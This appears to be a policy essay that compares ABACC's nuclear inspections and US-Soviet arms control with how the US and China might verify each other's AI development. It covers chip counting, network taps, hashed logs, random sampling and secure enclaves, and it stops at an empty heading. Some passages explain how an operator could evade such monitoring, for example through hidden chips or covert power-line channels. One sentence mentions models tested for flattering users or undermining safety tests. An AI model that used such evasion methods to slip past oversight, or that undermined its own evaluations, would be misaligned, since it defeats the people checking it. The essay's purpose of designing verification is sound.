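The two ABACC directors whom Dunlap interviewed in 2014 disagreed about whether the model could be used in other regions. Orpet Peixoto, the Brazilian, believed that parts of it could work even in the Middle East, and expected that in about 30 years the IAEA would have "too much to do" to inspect every plant itself. His Argentine colleague, Sonia Fernández Moreno, doubted that the model would take hold outside South America.

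The case against copying ABACC in the Middle East is stronger than the case for it. ABACC verifies that two countries have no nuclear weapons. Israel is widely believed to have them, although it has never said so, and it could not join such a system without giving them up or excluding its most important nuclear plants. If it excluded those plants, its rivals would be opening all of theirs in exchange for very little. Iran would also object because Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and it would expect inspectors' reports to help them choose the next targets.

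Dunlap makes a similar point about imbalance, and concludes that ABACC might suit two nuclear-armed rivals such as India and Pakistan better than Israel and Iran or the two Koreas. The balance would help, but it is unclear what the inspectors would do. Both countries make material for weapons, so an inspectorate could not certify that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. It could inspect their civil power reactors, but the IAEA already inspects many of those. An agreement like New START, with declared numbers of weapons and a quota of visits to check them, would address what the two countries fear about each other.

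### The three conditions

Peixoto and Fernández named three conditions that Argentina and Brazil had to meet before they could found ABACC: technical alignment, political and military confidence in each other, and willingness to submit to strict inspection. The other rivals meet them to very different degrees:

| Rivals | Technical alignment | Confidence | Willingness to be inspected | Inspections |
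|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina and Brazil | Yes, after joint work on accounting | Considerable by 1990 | Yes, from 1990 | Since the early 1990s |
| United States and Soviet Union, later Russia | Yes, for missiles | Little | Yes, at listed sites | 1988 to 2020, with a break in 2010 |
| North and South Korea | No | Almost none | South yes, North no | None |
| India and Pakistan | Possible | Little | No sign of it | None; lists only |
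| Israel and Iran | No | None | No sign of it | None |

Technical alignment fits the other cases best. Peixoto meant by this that Argentina and Brazil had made their accounting systems compatible before they decided politically to create ABACC. The superpowers never worked together in that way, but they had similar weapons and agreed in advance on what counted as a missile, a launcher or a warhead. The two Koreas did not have comparable sites to show each other. North Korea's secret was a plutonium plant and South Korea's was the American bases on its territory, and the two sides had no common measure for trading access to one for access to the other.

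The condition about confidence fits Argentina and Brazil but not the superpowers, at least if it means trusting the other side's intentions.

Inspections took place in every case where both sides were willing to be inspected and in no others. This condition comes close to restating the result, because a government that lets inspectors in is by definition willing to be inspected. It does, however, distinguish accepting inspection from merely making promises. Peixoto and Fernández observed that many governments are more comfortable joining a nuclear-weapon-free zone than accepting a strict inspectorate, and Dunlap counted 114 countries in such zones, compared with two in ABACC.

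Governments' reasons for accepting or resisting inspection are more informative. The United States and the Soviet Union could each inspect the same kinds of sites that it had to open. Each also wanted the other's missiles limited, and the US Senate would probably not have approved the treaties without inspections. North Korea wanted diplomatic relations and an end to Team Spirit, the joint US-South Korean military exercise, and hoped to get both without admitting any South Korean inspectors.

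### Whether trust has to come first

Fernández thought that it did, and that in Argentina and Brazil it had started with the engineers. The American government has taken a similar position on its own rivals. Fujimoto and Benz report that its 2022 nuclear policy review said progress on verifiable arms control required "a foundation of trust".

The superpowers fit this view poorly. In 1983 the Soviet leadership seriously feared an American attack, and five years later Soviet officers were inspecting American bases. Neither government had come to rely on the other's word in the meantime, which is why they wrote such detailed inspection rules.

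Cheon reads the same history differently. He points out that inspections came at the end of a long process, after hotlines, advance notice of military activities and exchanges of data. In the test-ban talks that began in 1958, the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. By early 1963 the Soviets were offering two or three and the Americans wanted seven, so they settled for a partial ban that required no inspections. The Soviet position changed only under Mikhail Gorbachev. Even in 1986, on-site inspection was one of the last two obstacles to an agreement in Stockholm on military activities in Europe.

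The two readings are compatible because "trust" covers two different beliefs. The first is that the other side will keep its promise. The superpowers inspected each other because they lacked this belief. The second is that inspections will go as agreed, meaning that visitors will look only at what the rules allow and then leave, and that a misplaced crate will not cause a crisis. By 1987 the Americans and Soviets had enough of this second kind of trust, from decades of dealing with each other over smaller matters. The two Koreas had neither kind and tried to start with the most intrusive step. Cheon proposed observation flights over each other's territory alongside inspections, and expected the North to accept the flights easily because they required only partial openness.

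Satellites also helped the superpowers, because each could already see most of the other's missile bases and inspectors only had to add to what it knew. Cheon gives three reasons for the Korean failure, which are the lack of any such independent means of observation, the absence of trust, and the North's resistance to openness. Without its own satellites, the South would have depended on inspectors for nearly everything, so it asked for a great many inspections.

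The superpowers could also tolerate a little undetected cheating. If Russia had hidden 50 warheads, it would have exceeded the New START limit by about 3 per cent, and the United States could still have destroyed it. Even one hidden warhead in North Korea would have changed the military position on the peninsula. Two enemies can therefore accept fairly limited inspections if a little cheating would not matter. Otherwise, they need either much stricter inspections, which are harder to agree on, or a good deal of trust.

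Once inspections have started, they can survive a sharp loss of trust. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, American and Russian inspectors went on using their full quotas under New START for six years, until the pandemic stopped the visits. By the time travel was possible again, Russia was at war in Ukraine and could end the inspections simply by not restarting them.

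## How inspectors from rival AI powers could check each other

An inspector in a large AI data centre would see rows of nearly identical machines and could not tell by looking whether they were answering customers' questions or building a dangerous new system. By contrast, an American inspector at a Russian missile base could count warheads, and an Argentine inspector at a Brazilian fuel plant can weigh uranium.

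AI powers are states whose territory or companies hold a large share of the computing power and skill needed to build the most capable AI. No two of them inspect each other today, but researchers have worked out in some detail how they might do it, and companies and government institutes have tried a few parts of the process.

### What there is to inspect

Developers train an AI model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are a computer file. Using the trained model to answer questions or do work, called inference, also takes chips.

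Inspectors could check four things:

| Object | What the other side wants to know | Possible method |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | How many the country has, and where | Follow chips from the factory, count them on site, watch them with cameras |
| Data centres | Whether the operator has declared all the work its chips do | Monitor the network, the power supply and the building |
| Training runs | Whether anyone has trained a model that is too large or of a forbidden kind | Re-run part of the recorded work and account for the chips' time |
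| Finished models | Whether the model passes agreed safety tests | Test a copy that neither side can tamper with |

Chips are the easiest of these to control. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) points out that chips are physical objects, unlike data and algorithms, and that few companies can make them. Only the Dutch firm ASML supplies the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes most of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at splitting one training run among many sites.

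To check training runs, inspectors could account for the time chips spend working, much as nuclear inspectors account for material. An imaginary data centre has 10,000 chips, which in a 30-day month can work for:

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours

If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 6.9 million of those hours, 0.3 million remain unexplained. Suppose the agreement bans any training run of more than 5 million chip-hours. This data centre would have to hide 0.3 million chip-hours a month for nearly 17 months to break the limit, but twenty such centres working together could do it in one month. Nuclear accountants have the same problem with measurement errors at large plants. A limit set in chip-hours also becomes less useful over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

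Tests of finished models raise a different problem, because both sides have secrets to protect. The developer does not want to hand over its weights, and the tester does not want to reveal its questions, since the developer could train the model to answer them. The 2025 paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* treats this as the central difficulty of outside testing and finds that existing methods protect the testers' secrets especially badly. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors must confirm that they are testing the model the developer actually uses, and that the science of such tests is still young.

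### Why computation is harder to inspect than uranium

Nuclear work leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a cotton cloth, but a computation leaves very little for them to find. Satellite pictures can show how big a data centre is, but not what its chips are computing. Power readings reveal a little more, because training and inference draw electricity in different patterns, but Scher and Thiergart expect the two to be hard to tell apart when the operator is trying to deceive inspectors.

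Software can also be copied. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium from a store, the next stocktake will be 8 kg short, but if someone copies a model, the inventory looks the same because the original is still there. Inspectors can therefore keep a balance sheet for chips and chip time, but not for models. A model trained openly at an inspected site might end up running at a secret one.

AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material mainly because inspectors would need to examine the secrets themselves. Brazil could screen its centrifuges at Resende from view and still let inspectors measure the uranium going in and out. With AI, the evidence is the weights, code and training data, and anyone who obtains the weights can use the model. Armed forces also worry that an enemy could use a full list of their data centres to choose targets.

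Most designs therefore have a machine examine the secret material and report only its conclusion. Arms-control laboratories have built simple machines of this kind. One, CIVET, analyses radiation readings from a nuclear warhead and gives inspectors only a yes-or-no answer.

### One inspection, step by step

The most detailed plan for AI inspections is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. It assumes that the inspected government wants to cheat, the inspecting government wants to steal secrets, and both have excellent hackers. The draft starts with the equipment already running, so the first two steps below come mainly from Scher and Thiergart.

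Suppose American inspectors are checking a data centre in China under an agreement between the two countries that nobody may run a model until it has passed certain tests.

China would declare its data centres and the chips in each. American officials would compare the declaration with factory records and with intelligence from satellites and spies.

During the visit, the inspectors count the chips and set up cameras to show whether any leave. They also check that every data cable out of the building passes through a monitoring point. To make espionage harder, China may insist on a team of people from varied backgrounds who watch one another. After the visit, cameras and guards watch the entrances, the cabling and the perimeter. Sensors scan for radio or sound signals that could carry data past the monitors, and they send the Americans only an alarm.

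**Monitoring equipment.** At the monitoring point, the inspectors install network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. To make a tap acceptable to both governments, both could examine its circuits and code and then seal it. Harack and colleagues think this could work for simple devices, especially if the two sides make them together in an older type of chip factory.

Cankaya is more pessimistic. A saboteur can alter a chip's behaviour through tiny changes in the chemical treatment of the silicon, which are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

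In Cankaya's plan, the two governments therefore rely on joint examination only for parts that contain no logic, such as splitters, fused glass fibres that send the same light down two paths. The United States supplies its own tap, and a splitter gives China a copy of everything the tap sends out. China's equipment then relays the signal, removing any message hidden in its timing or in the light itself. Another splitter lets the United States confirm that China relayed the signal honestly. The plan uses seals only as an extra precaution.

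**Logging.** The tap sends the Americans hashes of the traffic, not the traffic itself. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a block of data. The same data always gives the same hash, the slightest change gives a different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. China keeps the data and a list of the work that each part represents. If China later alters a record, the hash will no longer match, much as a broken seal shows that a container may have been opened.

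Some time later, the United States chooses a random sample of the hashes. China feeds the matching data into a guarded enclosure inside its own data centre, so the data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. The enclosure contains three small groups of computers. The United States trusts one group, China trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each group checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation, and decides whether the model and its use were allowed. If all three agree, the enclosure releases a pass or a fail.

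The check can go wrong in several ways:

- If China cannot produce data that match the hash, it has failed.
- If the re-run gives a different answer, China may have lied about the work, or there may be a technical fault.
- If the three groups of computers disagree, the enclosure releases nothing and the two governments investigate.

An American computer could be rigged to raise false disagreements, each of which would reveal to Washington the answer to one yes-or-no question about the secret data. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance on how many disagreements to tolerate.

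They would also need a way to tell cheating from accidents, such as a cosmic ray that flips a digit in a computer's memory. Cankaya wants an agreed series of steps, each revealing more than the last, that ends in a finding of error or malice, but does not specify the steps. ABACC's rules similarly do not define a "serious" breach.

Re-running the work exactly is hard because computers round numbers as they go, so adding the same figures in a different order can change the last digits. Operators could solve this by recording the model, the hardware and software, how they divided the work, and how many requests the chips handled together. Cankaya has reproduced this rounding for Qwen3 4B, a small public model, using software that was not built for speed.

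Under this plan, American inspectors would learn much less in China than Argentine engineers learn at a Brazilian plant. The two governments could therefore reassure other countries more easily, by sharing the verdicts without giving away further secrets. Outsiders would still have to consider whether the United States and China were colluding, so they would care who controlled the third group of computers.

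### What 300 checks can find

A busy data centre produces far too many records for anyone to re-run them all. Random checks work well if cheating is fairly common. Suppose that 1 per cent of the records are false and the Americans check 300. The chance that they find at least one false record is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The answer is nearly the same whether the data centre holds a million records or a billion. What matters is the share that are false:

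| Random checks | Chance of finding one if 1% are false | Chance of finding one if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

As with hidden warheads under New START, a long violation is much more likely to be caught than a short one. If 0.1 per cent of each day's records are false and inspectors check 300 a day, they will probably find no false records on the first day, but after ten days and 3,000 checks they will have a 95 per cent chance of having found at least one. If a single forbidden job takes up one record in a million, inspectors making 300 checks would have only a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it.

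These figures assume that a check always detects a false record. If it detected only half of them, the chance of catching a 1 per cent violation with 300 checks would fall from 95 to about 78 per cent. It is easy to check that a model is on an approved list, but harder to judge whether someone used it for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert propaganda campaign. Cankaya suggests that AI programs inside the enclosure could make this judgement, but a cheat might write text to mislead them.

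### What the checks would miss

Random checks reveal nothing about a data centre that nobody has declared. Suppose that factory records show a country has received a million AI chips, but inspectors find only 950,000 at declared sites. The other 50,000 may be broken, in another country or in a secret data centre. In a month they could perform:

50,000 × 24 × 30 = 36 million chip-hours

That is 120 times the unexplained work at the hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips, and seven times the hypothetical limit on a training run. A government worried about cheating should probably care more about the chip count than about a few extra random checks.

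Even a complete count would depend on factory records, and a country might make chips in secret or adapt powerful consumer graphics cards. Intelligence agencies and informers would do most of the searching for hidden sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes staff interviews and programmes to protect whistle-blowers. Both are fairly easy to set up, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

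The same methods could be tried first on exported chips, because the United States already wants to know where those chips go. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists several ways to find out, including live video tours of data centres in which an auditor tells staff where to point the camera. It rates these tours as relatively well established.

The operator of a declared site could also run forbidden work and send the results out by a route that avoids the taps, such as faint signals in the power lines. Cankaya does not expect to stop this completely, but thinks it practical to keep hidden channels below about a kilobit per second. At that speed, a 100-gigabyte model would take 25 years to send, while a 3,000-character page of text would take 24 seconds. The limit would therefore protect well against the theft of a model, but an operator could still use one secretly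 and send out the text it produced.

### Where the designs disagree

The four main designs have much in common, but they differ over what evidence to trust and where to examine it:

| Design | Main evidence | Where the re-running happens | How soon it could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip counts, site visits and several technical checks | A data centre that both sides trust | Visits at once; most other methods after years of research |
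| Baker and colleagues | Six separate kinds of evidence, three of them from people | Small groups of computers that both sides guard | Interviews and whistle-blower schemes soon; the technical methods after much more work |
| Harack and colleagues | Records certified by the chips or by network equipment | A neutral data centre that the parties build together | Within a few years, with serious effort |
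| Cankaya | Hashes of network traffic | An enclosure inside the inspected data centre | Meant to take weeks or months to install, once somebody has built and tested it |

The sharpest disagreement is over whether to rely on the AI chips themselves. Some recent chips have a secure enclave, a locked area in which a program can run without the computer's owner seeing its data. Harack and colleagues would use these enclaves in one version of their scheme because they already exist, so governments could start quickly. But governments would have to trust the company that makes the enclave, and Cankaya would not ask rival governments to rely on the chip industry. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a well-equipped state. Network taps therefore look like the better choice for an agreement between the United States and China, although they will take longer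 to develop.

A neutral data centre would be easier to guard than hundreds of separate enclosures, but each country would have to send its most valuable secrets there. Putting an enclosure in every data centre would keep those secrets in their own country but create many more places where they could leak.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to restrict what chips can do, so that inspectors need to know less about what the chips are doing. Engineers could connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry a model's text answers, but not the data flows needed for a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine the cables but not the code running on the chips.

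### What exists and what does not

Much of the equipment exists in some form, but nobody has put it together:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Site visits, chip counts and cameras | Usable now |
| Network taps | On sale, but not in a form that rival governments could both trust |
| Secure enclaves in chips | On sale, and used in a test of a commercial model |
| Removing hidden messages from network traffic | Prototype at Rice University |
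| Exact re-running of AI work | Demonstrated on a small model |
| Mathematical proof in place of re-running | Demonstrated on a medium-sized model |
| Gateway that hashes all of a data centre's traffic | Design only |
| Enclosure with three parties' computers | Design only |
| Neutral data centre | Design only |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Network taps can monitor continuously, and other industries have used them for years. For example, the company that runs the Frankfurt stock exchange installed 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic.

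The gateway is probably the most important missing piece. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for one that would sit between a data centre and the internet. The paper estimates that a demonstration model would cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a comparatively small sum for parts. That is very little for a technology that an international agreement might depend on, though making the device resist a determined government would cost much more.

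Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the guarded enclosure. They let an operator prove mathematically that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Researchers have produced one for a model with 13 billion weights in 803 seconds on a single chip, a rate of about 108 a day. According to Cankaya, 100 chips working at that rate could check a fleet of 200,000. If a day's proofs all succeeded, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the fleet's work had broken the rules. A model a hundred times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same assurance. The remaining obstacle is rounding, because the proofs use whole numbers and do not yet reproduce an AI chip's exact results.

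### Trials so far

Nobody has yet tried a complete inspection of this kind. The trials so far have all tested finished models, and none was between rival governments.

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for working with private data, ran a trial with the AI company Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The trial tested whether a tester and a developer could use an enclave without showing each other their secrets. Anthropic and the institute used public stand-ins for those secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model, and the institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset. Each side read and approved the code before it ran.

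Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the exercise took 28 minutes. The computers needed only 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The tester could see the model's internal design, which a real developer would want to hide.

Two trials with real secrets followed in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind let two outside groups test one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an American research institute, used unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content. The testers never saw the model's weights, and Google DeepMind never saw the questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation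 of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

In the test described in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the enclave first produced a signed hash of all the software it was running, so that each side could check for unwanted programs. The two sides waited for this hash before sending in the model and the questions over encrypted connections. The enclave then ran the test, sent the overall scores to the testers and shut down.

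The method fails if the cloud company and the chip maker collude. In these trials Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the testers relied on the chip makers not to help Google cheat. That risk was reasonable for a research institute, but it would be much bigger for the Chinese government if it relied on American chip makers not to help the US government.

The nearest thing so far to mutual inspection came in 2025, when two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, tested each other's models and published the results. They looked for faults such as flattering users, helping with misuse and being able to undermine safety tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. VentureBeat reported that both companies found that models designed to reason before answering were better at resisting attempts to bypass their safety rules, while general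 chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

Each company let a rival look for faults in its models and publish what it found, which is more than most companies would accept. But the models were already public, so the exercise could not have uncovered a secret model. Neither company checked the other's chips or training runs.

Governments have also tested foreign companies' models, but on friendly terms. Britain's AI Security Institute works with OpenAI and Anthropic to find weaknesses in their safeguards. The institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes these arrangements as voluntary. The American standards agency, NIST, is working with OpenMined on secure testing and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

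Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for teams of experts who try to defeat the equipment. Two companies could start by each installing taps in one of the other's data centres and re-running a sample of the work, while a separate team tried to hide a training run from them.

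## Whether AI powers meet the conditions for mutual inspection

Even if engineers finished all the equipment for AI inspections, the United States and China would still have to be willing to admit each other's inspectors. These two countries matter most because they have most of the world's AI computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China has about 15 per cent.

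The argument for copying ABACC is that Argentina and Brazil were rivals and still managed to inspect each other, so the leading AI states could do it too. It depends on seven premises, and Argentina and Brazil did not fully meet all of them:

| Premise | Argentina and Brazil around 1990 |
|---|---|
| Each government fears the other more than it wants secrecy | Partly; the fear was modest, but each had already shown the other its enrichment plant |
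| Each would sooner admit the other's inspectors than a world agency's | Argentina in 1985, Brazil never |
| The two are near enough to equal | Yes, once both could enrich uranium |
| Their own people have the expertise | Yes |
| Access would not hand over an advantage | Mostly; Brazil later screened its centrifuges |
| The governments can bind whoever runs the sites | Yes; state bodies ran the most sensitive plants |
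| Other states would accept the result | No |

A missing condition need not rule out mutual inspection if the two governments can make up for it. Argentina and Brazil, for example, dealt with foreign doubts by letting in IAEA inspectors.

### Talks without inspectors

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other about accidents, but they had announced no inspections.

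Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping talked about AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. American limits on chip exports were not on the agenda (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

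The two presidents met in Washington later that week, and both governments then announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They did not fully agree on what to call the subject. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) still uses "AI". The difference is small, but American and Soviet inspectors needed agreed definitions before they could count anything.

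Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to use the channel. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Earlier hotlines have a poor record. China did not answer American calls after the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001, according to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Inspections on a fixed timetable, like ABACC's, do not depend on a government answering calls in a crisis, although the end of New START inspections shows that governments can stop inspections too.

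On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This may be the most useful item on the agenda, because Argentina and Brazil made their accounting systems compatible before they created ABACC.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later neither side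 had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

A promise to have a human approve each strike would be hard to inspect. A weapon that requires this approval may look exactly like one that does not, and an operator might switch between the two by changing the software.

Argentina and Brazil were at roughly this stage in November 1985, when they had a joint working group but had not yet seen each other's secret plants. They agreed to inspections five years later, after their presidents had toured the plants as guests. By analogy, the next step for the United States and China would be to visit each other's data centres.

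### Fear of the rival

Vice-President JD Vance gave one of the clearest signs that American leaders worry about what China would do under an agreement. Asked whether the United States would consider pausing AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Inspection is meant to solve this problem, which *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls the assurance dilemma. Two rivals may both want a deal but refuse it because neither can tell whether the other would keep its word.

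On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo makes verification equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

But the two governments also want to win the AI race. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, even as his officials were discussing them with China. Xi urged at the same summit that AI remain under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators suspected Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead.

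Inspection can help a government that would be content if both sides held back. In 1990, Argentina was content to go without a bomb if Brazil did too. Inspection helps much less when a government mainly fears coming second, because an honest report that its rival is making rapid progress would increase that fear.

Inspection also requires commitments that inspectors can check, and neither country has yet promised the other to limit its computing power, its training runs or the models it releases. This is a bigger obstacle than secrecy. Inspection by itself would not change what the two governments want, though a serious accident might.

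### A peer or a world agency

Past treaties suggest that two powerful rivals would rather inspect each other than bring in an international body. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) studied 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties supplied the inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time, about ten times as often as bilateral ones.

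The United States has also shown little enthusiasm for worldwide AI governance. Like Britain, it refused to sign a joint declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

These figures come from treaties that governments concluded, so they leave out cases in which rivals refused inspectors of any kind. Brazil refused both Argentine and IAEA inspectors in 1985. The United States and China may likewise want neither peer inspectors nor a world agency for AI, in which case it would matter little which of the two they preferred.

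Chinese writing on verification does not always favour inspection by peers either. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that verification should come before trust, as it did in Cold War arms control. Dong says checks should be "continuous, independent and jointly designed", with third parties running tests that others can repeat, and wants scientists from Europe, Singapore and elsewhere to help develop them.

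Dong also explains why Beijing distrusts the present arrangements. American institutions largely write the standards, American companies build the models that the standards cover, and only some countries' institutions get access to those models. Beijing sees such a system as inseparable from the companies' interests. Washington gets little reassurance from an open safety pledge that no outsider can verify.

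This is one scholar's view and not an offer from the Chinese government. But it overlaps with American proposals more than one might expect from the two countries' public argument. Both call for checks that would work between enemies without revealing a model's weights.

### Five times the computing power

According to Gomes's figures, the United States has about five times as much AI computing power as China. This gap makes it harder to write rules that both sides would consider equal.

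Suppose the United States has 500 large AI data centres, China has 100, and each side may make 20 inspections a year. These figures are invented, but they keep the ratio of five to one.

Share of Chinese sites that Americans could visit: 20 ÷ 100 = 20%

Share of American sites that the Chinese could visit: 20 ÷ 500 = 4%

China could complain that it was opening a far larger share of its industry. If each side could visit a fifth of the other's sites instead, Chinese inspectors would make 100 visits a year and American inspectors only 20, and the United States would be the one to complain. ABACC has a milder version of this problem, with 50 sites in Argentina and 25 in Brazil.

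The United States and China are close enough in AI for each to worry about the other. The gap between their models' capabilities is much smaller than their gap in chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States had paused in late 2025, the nearest Chinese company would have caught up in only about six months.

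Brazil's nuclear officials resisted a deal while Argentina was ahead and became easier to persuade once Brazil could enrich uranium too. If Chinese officials reason the same way, they may want to catch up in chips before they accept limits, or ask the United States to end its export controls in return. Washington seems unlikely to agree soon. It tightened those controls just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance.

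Export controls create another difficulty, one that the nuclear comparison does not show. An inspection system would probably start with each country declaring its chips. Gomes reports that American prosecutors have broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. If smuggled chips have reached Chinese data centres, an honest declaration would expose them and help the United States find the suppliers, so China would have good reason to leave them out. The two governments might need an amnesty for chips already acquired, so that an honest first declaration did not lead to punishment.

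### Who would do the inspecting

Both countries have plenty of people who understand advanced AI. China also has a counterpart to Western governments' safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its origins.

Mutual inspection requires organisations that can run it, as well as experts. Argentina and Brazil each had a nuclear commission that could supply inspectors and negotiate the technical rules. The United States has no clear equivalent for AI. Several agencies have some role in advanced AI, but none is clearly in charge of testing models, deciding on their release or negotiating with China about them. An executive order of June 2026 began to set up a classified testing process, but the process is voluntary and mainly covers cyber risks. China has a similar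 problem, with authority and expertise often in different organisations, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Pay is another problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even at the narrowest point the gap is nearly fourfold:

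500,000 ÷ 130,000 ≈ 3.8

AI powers could staff inspections the way ABACC does, by borrowing engineers for about 12 days a year each while they keep their ordinary jobs. A hundred AI engineers lending two weeks a year would provide about as much work as ABACC gets now, and nobody would have to give up a high salary.

The people best qualified to be inspectors work for the companies under inspection or for their direct competitors. An engineer from an American AI company would be an excellent inspector in a Chinese data centre, but American intelligence might try to recruit the engineer before the trip, and Chinese intelligence might try during it. Retired engineers and academics would be safer, but their knowledge would quickly go out of date because the field changes every few months.

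### What inspectors might take home

Former American officials have argued that AI safety talks help Washington by offering insight into China's advances and weaknesses, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. That gives China good reason to say little in such talks, and inspectors would learn far more than diplomats do.

American officials worry about theft. A White House memo by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, alleged "industrial-scale" Chinese theft of the most advanced American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). A government that believes this will not readily let Chinese officials into the buildings where American companies keep their models. Scher and colleagues admit that verification under their own plan could leak sensitive information, and their inspectors would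 at first need continuing physical access to the chips.

The best answer is to limit what inspectors learn. Amodo describes a system in which the two sides choose a few narrow claims to check, such as that certain chips are running existing models rather than training new ones. The inspected company keeps its weights, data and customer records private. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures.

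Some information may also be less valuable than governments assume. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that frontier companies in the United States and China probably already know their industry's general technical figures, so publishing them would not change the balance between the two countries. This is plausible for industry-wide trends but not for a company's model weights or newest training methods.

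Until equipment of this kind is ready, admitting inspectors would be risky, and the country with the better models would have more to lose. Brazil could put a screen in front of its centrifuges in 2004, but equipment that does the same job for AI still needs years of development.

### Binding the companies

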